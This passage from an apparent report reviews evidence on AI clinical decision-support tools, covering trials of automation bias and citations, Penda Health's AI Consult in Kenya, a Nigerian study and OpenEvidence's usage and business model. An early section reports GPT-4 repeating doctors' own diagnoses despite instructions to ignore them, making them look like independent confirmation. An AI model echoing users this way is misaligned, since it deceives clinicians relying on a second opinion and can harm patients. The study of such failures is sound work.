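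The trial by Everett and colleagues gives better evidence that how doctors work with AI matters. Doctors without AI scored nearly the same in this trial as in the 2024 one, and GPT-4 alone also scored about the same in both. Only doctors with AI did much better in the second trial, so the new instructions probably helped. Doctors were also more used to AI by then, which could explain part of the gain.

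In the trial, one group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered first and could then revise. The groups' overall scores did not differ clearly. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI unexpectedly tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the chat included them, and 3% of the time when it did not. The AI did this despite instructions to ignore the doctor's views. A doctor who gets the same three diagnoses back may take them as confirmation from a second opinion.

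A different risk is that doctors who see the AI's answer first will defer to it. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) tested AI advice on skin conditions with 623 lay people and 153 primary care doctors. Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, described the version published in August 2026 in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. According to that account, doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own. Deferring raises doctors' scores when the AI is usually right, as it was in the trial by Everett and colleagues, but lowers them when the AI is wrong.

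Doctors could avoid both problems by deciding on a diagnosis first and not mentioning it when they ask the AI. The kidney trial came close to this, since GPT-5's suggestions were fixed in advance and could not be influenced by the doctor's answer. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a bad suggestion. That is reassuring, but the 69 seem to include answers on which GPT-5 was also right, so the doctors may have had few chances to be misled. Doctors who have already committed to an answer may also reject more good advice.

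In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), AI help improved doctors' accuracy whether they received it during their reasoning or afterwards. The researchers reported results for only five junior specialists, too few to show which timing is better.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

Good models make too few mistakes for an ordinary trial to show much about automation bias, so researchers plant errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) used this method with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six cases and could consult or ignore GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged, while the other half got serious mistakes in the recommendations for three of the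 six cases.

The doctors with unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with the planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger among doctors who read the bad advice.

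These doctors had learned to evaluate AI answers critically and were free to ignore them, so a reminder to use clinical judgment probably isn't enough protection. But the trial measured the harm from wrong answers, and real tools should be wrong much less than half the time. It also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The benefits in the other trials already account for this kind of harm, since the models there also made mistakes, but a tool that improves the average decision can still lead some doctors to a diagnosis they would otherwise have rejected.

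Other studies differ on how easily incorrect AI advice misleads doctors. *AI Consilium* cites a 2023 experiment in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not prevent this. In the study by Xu and colleagues, primary care doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when it gave a convincing explanation. Medical students were more easily misled. Explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong.

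Experience with the condition probably explains some of this. A doctor who has seen hundreds of rashes can compare the AI's explanation with what they know. Doctors will often use Mayo's chat for problems outside their own field, where they may be more like medical students.

Specialists can catch many errors in their own field. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the answers from AMIE, a research system, and usually identified them before they could do harm. That figure excludes any hallucinations the cardiologists missed. AMIE corrected itself when a cardiologist asked about a hallucination. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, one doctor noticed that GPT-4 had added a fever that the case did not mention, and GPT-4 also corrected itself at once. But a model that changes its answer so easily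 may also do so when the doctor is wrong.

### Whether sources help doctors catch errors

Mayo's chat cites peer-reviewed papers, which should in principle let a doctor catch a wrong answer. Of these trials, the one by Chanda and colleagues tested this most directly. After seeing CORA's answer, the doctors judged whether each cited passage supported it, then kept or changed their own answer.

In 48 cases, the doctor's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong. Doctors kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the passages CORA cited supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

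Doctors were also more likely to accept correct advice when they found the citations convincing. When CORA was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong, doctors adopted CORA's answer in 77% of cases if they saw support for it in the cited passages and in 34% if they did not. Overall, doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The figures on wrong advice come from very few cases, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some who found the answer persuasive may have read support into the passages. Harder questions may also have led to both misleading passages and less certain doctors. Most importantly, no group saw the answers without citations, so the study cannot show whether the doctors would have caught more or fewer errors without them. None of the other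 trials here settles that either.

The conditions were also more favorable than in a clinic. The doctors had to judge every passage, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences, whereas a doctor using Mayo's tool may never open the cited paper. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that a famous source would not sway the doctors. Mayo's users will know whose tool they are using, and clinicians in the 2009 AskMayoExpert trial were more confident in answers they found there. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which references, even random ones, raised non-experts' trust in AI answers.

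Misleading citations are probably common, since the quotes that Zhang and colleagues checked often supported only part of a claim. Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should warn users when its search finds little, and distinguish sources that prove the answer from those merely on the same subject.

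## Studies in working clinics

Only studies with real patients can show whether decision support improves care. There seem to be no such studies of Mayo's chat, and no published randomized trials in US hospitals that measured how language-model decision support affects patients' health. The most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

### How AI Consult works at Penda

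Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year of supervised practice but is not a physician. In January 2025 Penda introduced a new version of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinical officers' work during the visit. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The health record sends the notes to a language model, GPT-4o, each time the clinician finishes one of five sections (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and drugs) and moves on. The model also gets a summary of relevant guidelines, details of Penda's clinics and examples of problems that should trigger a warning. It returns a color, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

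A green check mark means there is no concern. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow bell. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, for example because the patient does not need the antibiotic they just prescribed. The clinician can still leave the plan unchanged.

Penda took several attempts to work out when to check the notes. It first considered checking them only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to retract.

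### The 2025 study

Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult from 30 January to 18 April 2025. The final groups were 57 clinicians with access and 49 without. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, but the visits in the two groups they describe add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits from the written records. They did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, or that the study was about AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error.

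The main results cover the last seven weeks, when clinicians with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%) than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. The tool therefore prevented a diagnostic error in roughly one visit in 18.

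Some of the benefit probably came from coaching. In the first month, when clinicians had training but no follow-up, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be chance. Clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved almost as often as the other group would have. Penda then began sending each of them a personal score, compared with their colleagues' scores, and arranged regular coaching. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, against 40% in the other group. A hospital that installed a similar tool without this follow-up might get a result closer to the first month's.

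The ratings also depend on what clinicians wrote down. By the end of the study, a typical note had about 600 characters with AI Consult and 490 without it. If two clinicians treated a child the same way, the one who wrote more could get a better score. The raters also often disagreed. Their agreement score on whether a visit contained a diagnostic error was 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement should affect both groups equally, but a preference for longer notes would favor the AI group.

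OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and several others worked for Penda. The random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much this could have influenced the results, but OpenAI still helped decide how to measure the success of a product it sells.

### Whether patients recovered better

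Penda phones patients eight days after a visit to ask how they feel. Only about 39% of patients answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.23).

Patients' own reports may also be a poor measure of the quality of care. In a later analysis, 7.9% of patients who got an inappropriate drug sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate drugs. A patient with a cold may be happier with an unnecessary antibiotic than with advice to rest.

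Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients in the AI group. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had caused harm. But staff can only report problems they notice, so many of the less obvious harms would go unreported.

An earlier review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), looked directly for harmful advice. Physicians examined 1,469 visits from 2024, when clinicians had to click a button to get advice. The tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians followed it at least partly in 67 of them. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm. In 118 visits, the tool at least partly removed a risk already in the clinician's notes.

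### The randomized trial that followed

Penda and outside researchers then ran a larger trial of how AI Consult affected patients' health. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, from the University of Birmingham, calls it one of the first of its kind in the world. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

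The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and serious problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without AI (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 585 patients without AI and 90 with it. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is consistent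 with no benefit.

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

patients per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool. Because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, the researchers increased the sample size by half. They planned to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which takes about 7,000 patients in total before allowing for dropouts. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.7% takes about 95,000. Agweyu and colleagues cite a similar estimate of more than 100,000 patients for detecting modest effects on rare events, and they decided not to extend the trial.

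Clinicians' written decisions improved with AI in a sample of 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But there was no clear change in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient.

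The researchers also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and partly followed 57.3%. Unlike the 2025 study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so its result is closer to what an ordinary hospital could expect.

### When doctors examine the same patients

The raters in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) included doctors who had met the patients, unlike the physicians who rated clinicians' decisions at Penda. The study took place in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, where community health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, received feedback from a language model and then revised the plan. A doctor at the clinic separately examined and treated each patient, and later compared the health worker's two plans without being told which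 was which.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said the AI had helped them provide better care. But the doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the AI reduced that share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The AI slightly reduced the number of plans that left out a needed drug, but it also led health workers to order more tests that the doctors considered useless.

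Laboratory results supported the doctors' view. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anemia to patients with matching symptoms, even when nobody had ordered them. With AI, the health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

Doctors from a university and a teaching hospital then reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients. By their ratings, the AI reduced the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. By the clinic doctors' ratings for the same patients, the reduction was 3.6 points, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The reviewers may have understood the long-term risks better, or the clinic doctors may have known that some patients would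 not keep up the extra treatment.

The 59 patients were not a random sample, and the health workers had less training than a US doctor. The AI's advice never affected anyone's treatment, so the study could not measure its effect on patients' health. But the study raises a serious doubt about Penda's results, because Penda's clearest improvements also come from reviews of written records. A language model is good at making a plan look complete, and a reviewer who has only the plan cannot tell what the clinician failed to notice.

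### A pilot in an emergency department

*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) has the setting closest to a US hospital. It covers a four-week pilot of a tool called SHAKED in the emergency department of a large specialist hospital. The study followed 1,138 patients in two units, only one of which had the tool, according to Yesil (2026) in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*.

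Reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled answers appropriate, but patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each hour of a shift. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, though the department may also have been busier late in shifts. Doctors were more likely to use the tool when they needed a radiology consultation, so they may have saved it for cases where they expected it to help.

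| Study | Comparison | Effect on decisions | Effect on patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | 106 clinicians with or without automatic warnings | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Not feeling better: 3.8% with AI, 4.3% without |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya | 103 clinicians with or without automatic warnings | Better-rated diagnoses and treatment plans | Treatment failure: 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
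| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | The same health worker's plan before and after AI feedback | Little or no improvement, according to doctors who saw the patients | Not measured |
| SHAKED pilot | Two emergency units, one with the tool | Not compared; 99 of 100 sampled answers appropriate | Average stay of 4.9 hours in both units |

None of the differences in the last column was statistically significant.

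Agweyu and colleagues also cite two randomized trials of chatbots published in January 2026. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a chatbot that helps when patients move from primary care to a specialist. *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of one designed with members of the community for use in primary care. Neither chatbot's task is much like answering a specialist medical question for a clinician.

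*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a chat assistant that is closer in form to Mayo's tool. It uses retrieval and works inside the health record at a European university hospital. The study measured how clinicians used the assistant but not patient outcomes.

### Advice on request and automatic advice

Mayo's chat appears to respond only when a clinician asks a question, while the current AI Consult checks every visit. The difference matters most when a clinician has made a mistake and doesn't suspect it. For example, a doctor who is sure that a tired patient is depressed will not ask the chat about anemia.

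AI Consult also ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group, so the researchers could see which warnings it would have given. In cases from Penda's safety reports, it flagged a missed anemia workup, an unsafe prescription for a newborn, and a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat who later died. Korom and colleagues think the warnings might have prevented these lapses if the clinicians had seen and followed them. With a chat tool, the clinicians would have had to think to ask first.

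Penda's earlier version also ran only when the clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in 46.8% of visits from July to September 2024, although use rose during that time. In the visits that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed, 62% of clinicians' notes did not change after the advice.

However, the button sent the visit's notes and test results to the model, so the advice could cover problems the clinician had not thought of. In one case, a clinician had diagnosed a 25-year-old woman only with a runny nose. The model flagged blood results that suggested iron-deficiency anemia, and the clinician added this to the record. If Mayo's chat can read the record, a general question such as "have I missed anything?" could work the same way.

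Automatic advice also has drawbacks. When Penda's thresholds were too low, warnings appeared so often that clinicians started to ignore them. In early testing, acknowledging one red warning could trigger another check before the clinician had finished typing, and then another warning. Clinicians can also ignore good advice, as they mostly did in Mayo's 2016 trial.

Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes an automatic system that alerts a hospital's emergency team when a patient seems to be getting worse. Fewer inpatients died after the hospital introduced it, though other changes may explain the drop. The system predicts only one kind of event and is not a chatbot, but it can help a patient whose nurse and doctor have not noticed a problem.

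A chat does have the advantage of not interrupting anyone. The two approaches could work well together, with automatic warnings for a few dangerous mistakes and a chat for everything else. Public descriptions of Mayo's tool do not mention automatic warnings.

### From Nairobi to Mayo and to a community hospital

The patients at Penda were very different from Mayo's. In the 2025 trial, 60% had a fever or an infection, and only 136 of 9,347 (1.5%) were over 55. The trial therefore provides very little evidence about an 80-year-old with an irregular heartbeat and failing kidneys, a patient a doctor might well ask Mayo's chat about.

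The clinicians also differ. Penda's clinical officers treat patients of all ages for all kinds of illness, often without a senior colleague to consult. A Mayo cardiologist who treats heart disease every day and can easily consult colleagues probably makes fewer mistakes. If diagnostic errors occurred in 10% of Mayo visits and the tool prevented 16% of them, as in the 2025 study, it would prevent one error in about every 63 visits, compared with one in 18 at Penda. The tool might also prevent a smaller proportion of errors at Mayo, since specialists' errors are likely to be harder to spot.

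Penda isn't typical of clinics in poorer countries. It already audited its clinicians' work and had used simpler decision support for years, and OpenAI describes its focus on quality as "uniquely strong". Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards could benefit more, but such clinics may lack the staff to coach clinicians and the technology to make the tool fast enough to use.

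A community hospital in the US falls between Penda and Mayo. Its doctors may gain more from the chat than Mayo's specialists do, but they may be unable to follow some of its advice. If the chat recommends a scan that would be right at Mayo but that only large centers offer, the doctor has to send the patient elsewhere, find an alternative or go without, which could delay treatment.

Xi (2026) reports in *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs* that, across 200 cases, the tests and referrals language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians chose. Some of the extra tests may be worthwhile, but the health workers in Nigeria also ordered more tests for urinary infection and anemia after AI advice without finding significantly more cases.

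Penda adapted its tool extensively to local conditions. It included information in the model's instructions about common diseases and how its clinics treated them, and it stopped the tool from requesting tests the clinics did not have. Even so, clinicians wanted more advice based on Kenyan guidelines and on drugs they could get. The earlier version sometimes flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, which is normal at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 meters.

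A community hospital considering Mayo's tool could ask whether it can enter its own list of drugs, tests and specialists. If it can't, its doctors will have to adjust every answer to fit that list themselves.

### How to test Mayo's tool

A good trial would take place mainly in community hospitals and clinics, with a separate part at Mayo, because the benefit probably differs between them. Researchers would randomly assign whole clinics or care teams to one of three groups:

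- The first group would keep the health record and references it already has.
- The second would also get AskMayoExpert inside the record.
- The third would get the new chat and calculators.

Comparing the last two groups would show what the chat and calculators add to Mayo's written advice. Assigning individual patients would be simpler, but doctors would use what they learned from the chat to treat patients in the other groups. All three groups should get the same amount of teaching and coaching. Otherwise the trial could not separate the effect of the tool from that of the training, which was also a problem in Mayo's febrile neutropenia project.

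The researchers should count every eligible patient, whether or not the doctor opened the chat. Doctors will mostly ask about difficult cases, so patients whose doctors used the chat could do worse than others even if every answer was good.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) points out that deaths matter more than measures closely tied to the tool, but are affected by many other things. One reasonable compromise for the main outcome would be whether patients with atrial fibrillation get the right blood thinner at the right dose within three months, with strokes and serious bleeding over the following year as the second outcome.

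A trial would need about 1,900 patients per group to detect whether the tool raises the share of patients who get the right treatment from 70% to 75%, according to the formula used for Penda's trial. It would need about 23,000 per group to detect whether the tool reduces the share who have a stroke or serious bleed within a year from 4% to 3.4%. These percentages are assumptions, but they show why most trials measure doctors' decisions and why a small trial's null result on patients' health is hard to interpret.

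Atrial fibrillation is also only one of many topics the chat covers. To test the tool more broadly, independent doctors could examine a few hundred randomly chosen patients on the day of their visit, as in Nigeria, and write their own plans. This would reveal mistakes that the first doctor did not suspect and so never asked the chat about. It would be expensive, but reviewing only written notes could make the tool look better than it is.

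The trial should run for at least a year, since doctors' use of SHAKED fell by more than half in four weeks. Researchers should also record the time each visit takes, the cost of extra tests and transfers, and how often doctors follow harmful advice. Mayo updates the chat every day, so it would need to save each answer with the model version and source documents used.

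## Records of use and surveys of clinicians

There seem to be no usage figures yet for Mayo's chat, but surveys of clinicians and records from OpenEvidence, a free rival, give a good idea of what doctors will ask it. OpenEvidence is a medical chatbot from a US company of the same name. It answers questions with references to journal papers, and hundreds of thousands of clinicians use it every month.

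### How many clinicians use AI products

In May 2026 OpenEvidence told NBC News that about 650,000 US physicians, two-thirds of the total, used its chatbot, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The best check on this claim is a study by Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues, which JAMA published in October. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* and Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describe it. The researchers analyzed about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Over that time, the number of clinicians active each month rose from 355 to 703,265.

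These figures suggest that the company's claims are too high. Only 556,200 of the clinicians were physicians. If physicians made up the same share of users in June as over the whole period, about 411,000 of them used OpenEvidence that month. That would be 42% of US physicians, a remarkable share for a product launched in 2023. But the company claims that more than 65% use it each month and more than 50% each day, according to the investment research firm Sacra. Half of US physicians is about 490,000 people, so even the claimed daily figure is higher than the estimate for all of June. The study may have left out some accounts, or the company may define a user differently.

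The table puts the main figures side by side.

| Date | Figure | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| August–September 2025 | 36 of 54 clinicians at one hospital used AI in their work | Independent survey |
| December 2025 | About 18 million OpenEvidence consultations in the US | Company |
| March 2026 | 74% of physicians used AI daily | Doximity, which has its own medical chatbot |
| April 2026 | OpenEvidence used in nearly 27 million patient encounters | Company |
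| May 2026 | 30 million OpenEvidence questions and consultations | Company |
| June 2026 | 703,265 US clinicians active on OpenEvidence | JAMA study, from the company's records |
| August 2026 | UpToDate's AI product at about 2,500 US hospitals and health systems | Company |
| November 2026 | 56 clinicians testing ClinicalKey AI with patients' charts | Company |

The May figure comes from *Have a Thorny Medical Question?* (2026), a New York Times report. Divided among June's active users, it is about 43 questions each per month, or two per working day. At the rates in the 2014 review of clinical questions, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day tries to answer about six questions a day. OpenEvidence may therefore handle roughly a third of the questions its users look up. Two per day is an average, and some users probably ask ten questions a day while others ask one a week.

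Independent surveys also find widespread use, but they are small or cover a broader range of tasks. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* surveyed doctors and other clinicians who care for inpatients at a large academic hospital. Two-thirds of the 54 who replied used AI, but with so few replies, the true share could be anywhere from 53% to 78%. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Doctors are embracing AI, with reservations* reports that more than 80% of physicians use AI for work. That figure includes insurance paperwork, replies to patients' emails and summaries of notes, so it is a poor estimate of how many ask an AI system about treatment. Doximity's figure of 74%, reported in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, may have the same problem.

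In a 2025 survey of more than 1,000 physicians, OpenEvidence accounted for 45% of the AI use they reported, according to MedCity News (2026). The rest presumably includes ChatGPT and other general chatbots, but their share is unclear. In January 2026 OpenEvidence said an independent study showed that more US physicians use it than all other AI tools for physicians combined. If that study was this survey, the claim is true only if general chatbots don't count as tools for physicians, because 45% is less than half.

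UpToDate Expert AI is a chatbot version of the commercial reference that many doctors already use. Its owner, Wolters Kluwer (2026), reports that more than 90% of the US hospitals and health systems that subscribe to UpToDate's enterprise edition have adopted it. A hospital can adopt the product without many of its doctors using it, so this figure cannot be compared with OpenEvidence's count of people. It does mean that Mayo will often be selling to hospitals that already have an AI reference from a supplier they know.

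### OpenEvidence's start at Mayo

Mayo helped its largest rival get started. Mayo Clinic Platform runs a program called Accelerate, which gives young health technology companies technical mentoring and access to patient data without names or other identifying details. Accelerate has supported more than 130 companies since 2022, mostly in 30-week courses, according to *Mayo Clinic Platform Accelerate Launches Multiyear Pathway for 12 Clinical AI Startups* (Pennic, 2026).

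OpenEvidence called itself a Mayo Clinic Platform Accelerate company on an early version of its website and listed a Mayo faculty member on its medical advisory board. The paper *OpenEvidence* (Philip and Kurian, 2026) goes further and describes the company's 2023 launch as a collaboration with Mayo Clinic Platform. It is unclear what Mayo contributed beyond the usual mentoring and data, or whether it owns part of the company. A stake could be worth a lot, because investors recently valued OpenEvidence at $15 billion (Stenlund, 2026, *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*).

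The two products have become more alike. On its early website, OpenEvidence told users not to enter patients' personal information, so a doctor had to describe the case in general terms. On 4 December 2026, a month after Mayo's launch, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026) described a version for hospitals that works with any health record system. This version can show evidence that fits the record the clinician has open, and OpenEvidence will sign the contract that US privacy law requires before an outside firm handles patients' data. Hospitals pay no license or integration fee.

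This weakens one of the main arguments for Mayo's tool, that clinicians don't have to leave the record. Mayo still has its own specialists' advice, its own risk scores and its name. A hospital would have to decide whether these are worth paying for when a similar product is free.

OpenEvidence also announced on its early website that its software powered ClinicalKey AI, a product of the medical publisher Elsevier. The name on a medical chatbot may therefore be a poor guide to who built the software. However, public descriptions of Mayo's tool do not link it to OpenEvidence.

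### Solavia, a cancer tool from two other hospitals

Like Mayo, NYU Langone Health in New York is a leading hospital that sells its expertise as software. It developed the Solavia Decision Suite with the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston to help cancer doctors choose treatments. NYU Langone began using the suite on 30 June 2026 and now licenses it to other hospitals and cancer centers, according to *NYU Langone and Dana-Farber Co-Develop Solavia Decision Suite* (Pennic, 2026).

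Solavia works inside the health record and recommends treatments based on the patient's condition and the tumor's genetic features. For example, if a lung tumor has a mutation that a drug targets, the doctor could see that drug and the relevant guideline without searching for them. The two hospitals decide in advance which treatment suits which kind of patient, much as Mayo's specialists do in their care process models. The aim is partly to make doctors' choices more consistent.

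This task is narrower than answering any question from more than 35 specialties. It is also easier to check, because experts can review each branch of a treatment pathway before a doctor sees it but can't review every answer a chatbot might write. However, a doctor whose patient has both cancer and failing kidneys may need advice that no cancer pathway covers.

Pennic's report on Solavia has no results on accuracy, time saved or patients' health. Like Mayo, the two hospitals are relying largely on their reputations, at least in public.

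### Content, payment and evidence

| Product | Main content | Place in the record | Who pays | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo's tool | Mayo's medical knowledge and journal papers | Inside the record | Organizations in Mayo's programs, at an undisclosed price | None on the chat |
| OpenEvidence | Journal papers, some under license | Separate app, or inside the record in the hospital version | Mainly drug and device advertisers | Tests of answers, small early evaluations, records of use |
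| UpToDate Expert AI | UpToDate's articles and drug information | Part of the clinician's usual workflow | Subscribing hospitals | Tests of answers, older studies of UpToDate without AI |
| ClinicalKey AI | Elsevier's journals and books | Searches patients' charts in a pilot | Probably subscribing hospitals | Usefulness ratings from the pilot |
| Solavia | Cancer treatment pathways from two hospitals | Inside the record | Hospitals that buy a license | None in the launch report |

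Advertising is the most worrying way to pay for such a product. Sacra estimates that OpenEvidence was earning $300 million a year by July 2026. At 30 million questions a month, that is about 80 cents per question. A company that sells a blood thinner has a reason to pay for a doctor's attention just as the doctor is choosing one. The advertisement could affect the choice even if the answer is unbiased. None of the studies here tests whether OpenEvidence's advertisements change what doctors prescribe, but this would be easy to test if the company showed the advertisements to only some users.

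Subscriptions avoid this problem, but the hospital has to pay for them, and a small one may not be able to. They also give the hospital more control. For example, Wolters Kluwer gives its customers data on how their clinicians use the product. Individual doctors, by contrast, can sign up for OpenEvidence without asking anyone. datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*, a guide that seems to be for doctors in training, warns that OpenEvidence spread without a formal review at most hospitals. OpenEvidence's new hospital version may partly solve this.

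Mayo has a different potential conflict of interest because it treats patients as well as selling advice. A tool that recommended specialist centers too often could bring Mayo business. There is no sign that Mayo's chat does this, but an outside hospital could check by counting how often the chat suggests a referral.

The evidence is thin for all five products. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found only 11 studies of OpenEvidence, many limited in scope or confined to narrow fields. OpenEvidence did not invent references, and it did best on questions that guidelines cover clearly. It was less reliable on complex cases and sometimes misinterpreted papers it cited correctly. Since the company keeps changing the software, these results may be out of date.

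In Elsevier's pilot, ClinicalKey AI searches the patient's chart along with the medical literature, which Mayo's chat may or may not do. Clinicians at the four sites rated it highly for usefulness, but Health Data Management's *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts* (2026) notes that there are no results for patients yet. Ratings can also mislead. In the Nigerian study, health workers nearly always said the AI had helped, but doctors found almost no improvement.

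### What clinicians ask

Patel and colleagues used a language model to sort the 271 million questions by purpose and topic. About 52% were about patient care decisions. A third of physicians' questions were about treatment and management, and only 13.9% of all questions were about diagnosis. Treatment also seems to be a common topic on UpToDate, where about 30% of clinicians' questions are about drugs, according to Wolters Kluwer.

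Most of the experiments with written cases tested diagnosis, which is a fairly small part of what doctors use these products for. Testing whether Mayo's chat gives the right drug and dose would be more useful than giving it more diagnostic cases. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) took a step in this direction by testing AI products on 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had asked OpenEvidence.

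Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions were about something outside the clinician's own field. Emergency doctors had the highest share, which makes sense because they treat almost everything. This is encouraging for Mayo, which is selling advice from other specialties, but it also means clinicians often use these products where they are least able to spot a mistake.

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked the most questions per month. Among physicians, those who had graduated within the past ten years used OpenEvidence most relative to their numbers. Their share of use was 2.54 times their share of the workforce. For doctors still in training, the ratio was 1.84. The hospital survey found no clear link between experience and AI use, but it was too small to rule one out. In that survey, 69% of respondents with up to six years of practice used AI, compared with 61%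 of the rest.

Three of the study's authors worked for OpenEvidence, which supplied the data and had an interest in showing that it is popular. This conflict of interest matters less for a count of questions than for a judgment of the answers, but a check by an outside team with full access to the records would still be useful. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article for doctors, notes that JAMA's publisher also licenses its content to OpenEvidence.

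### Checking sources and keeping skills

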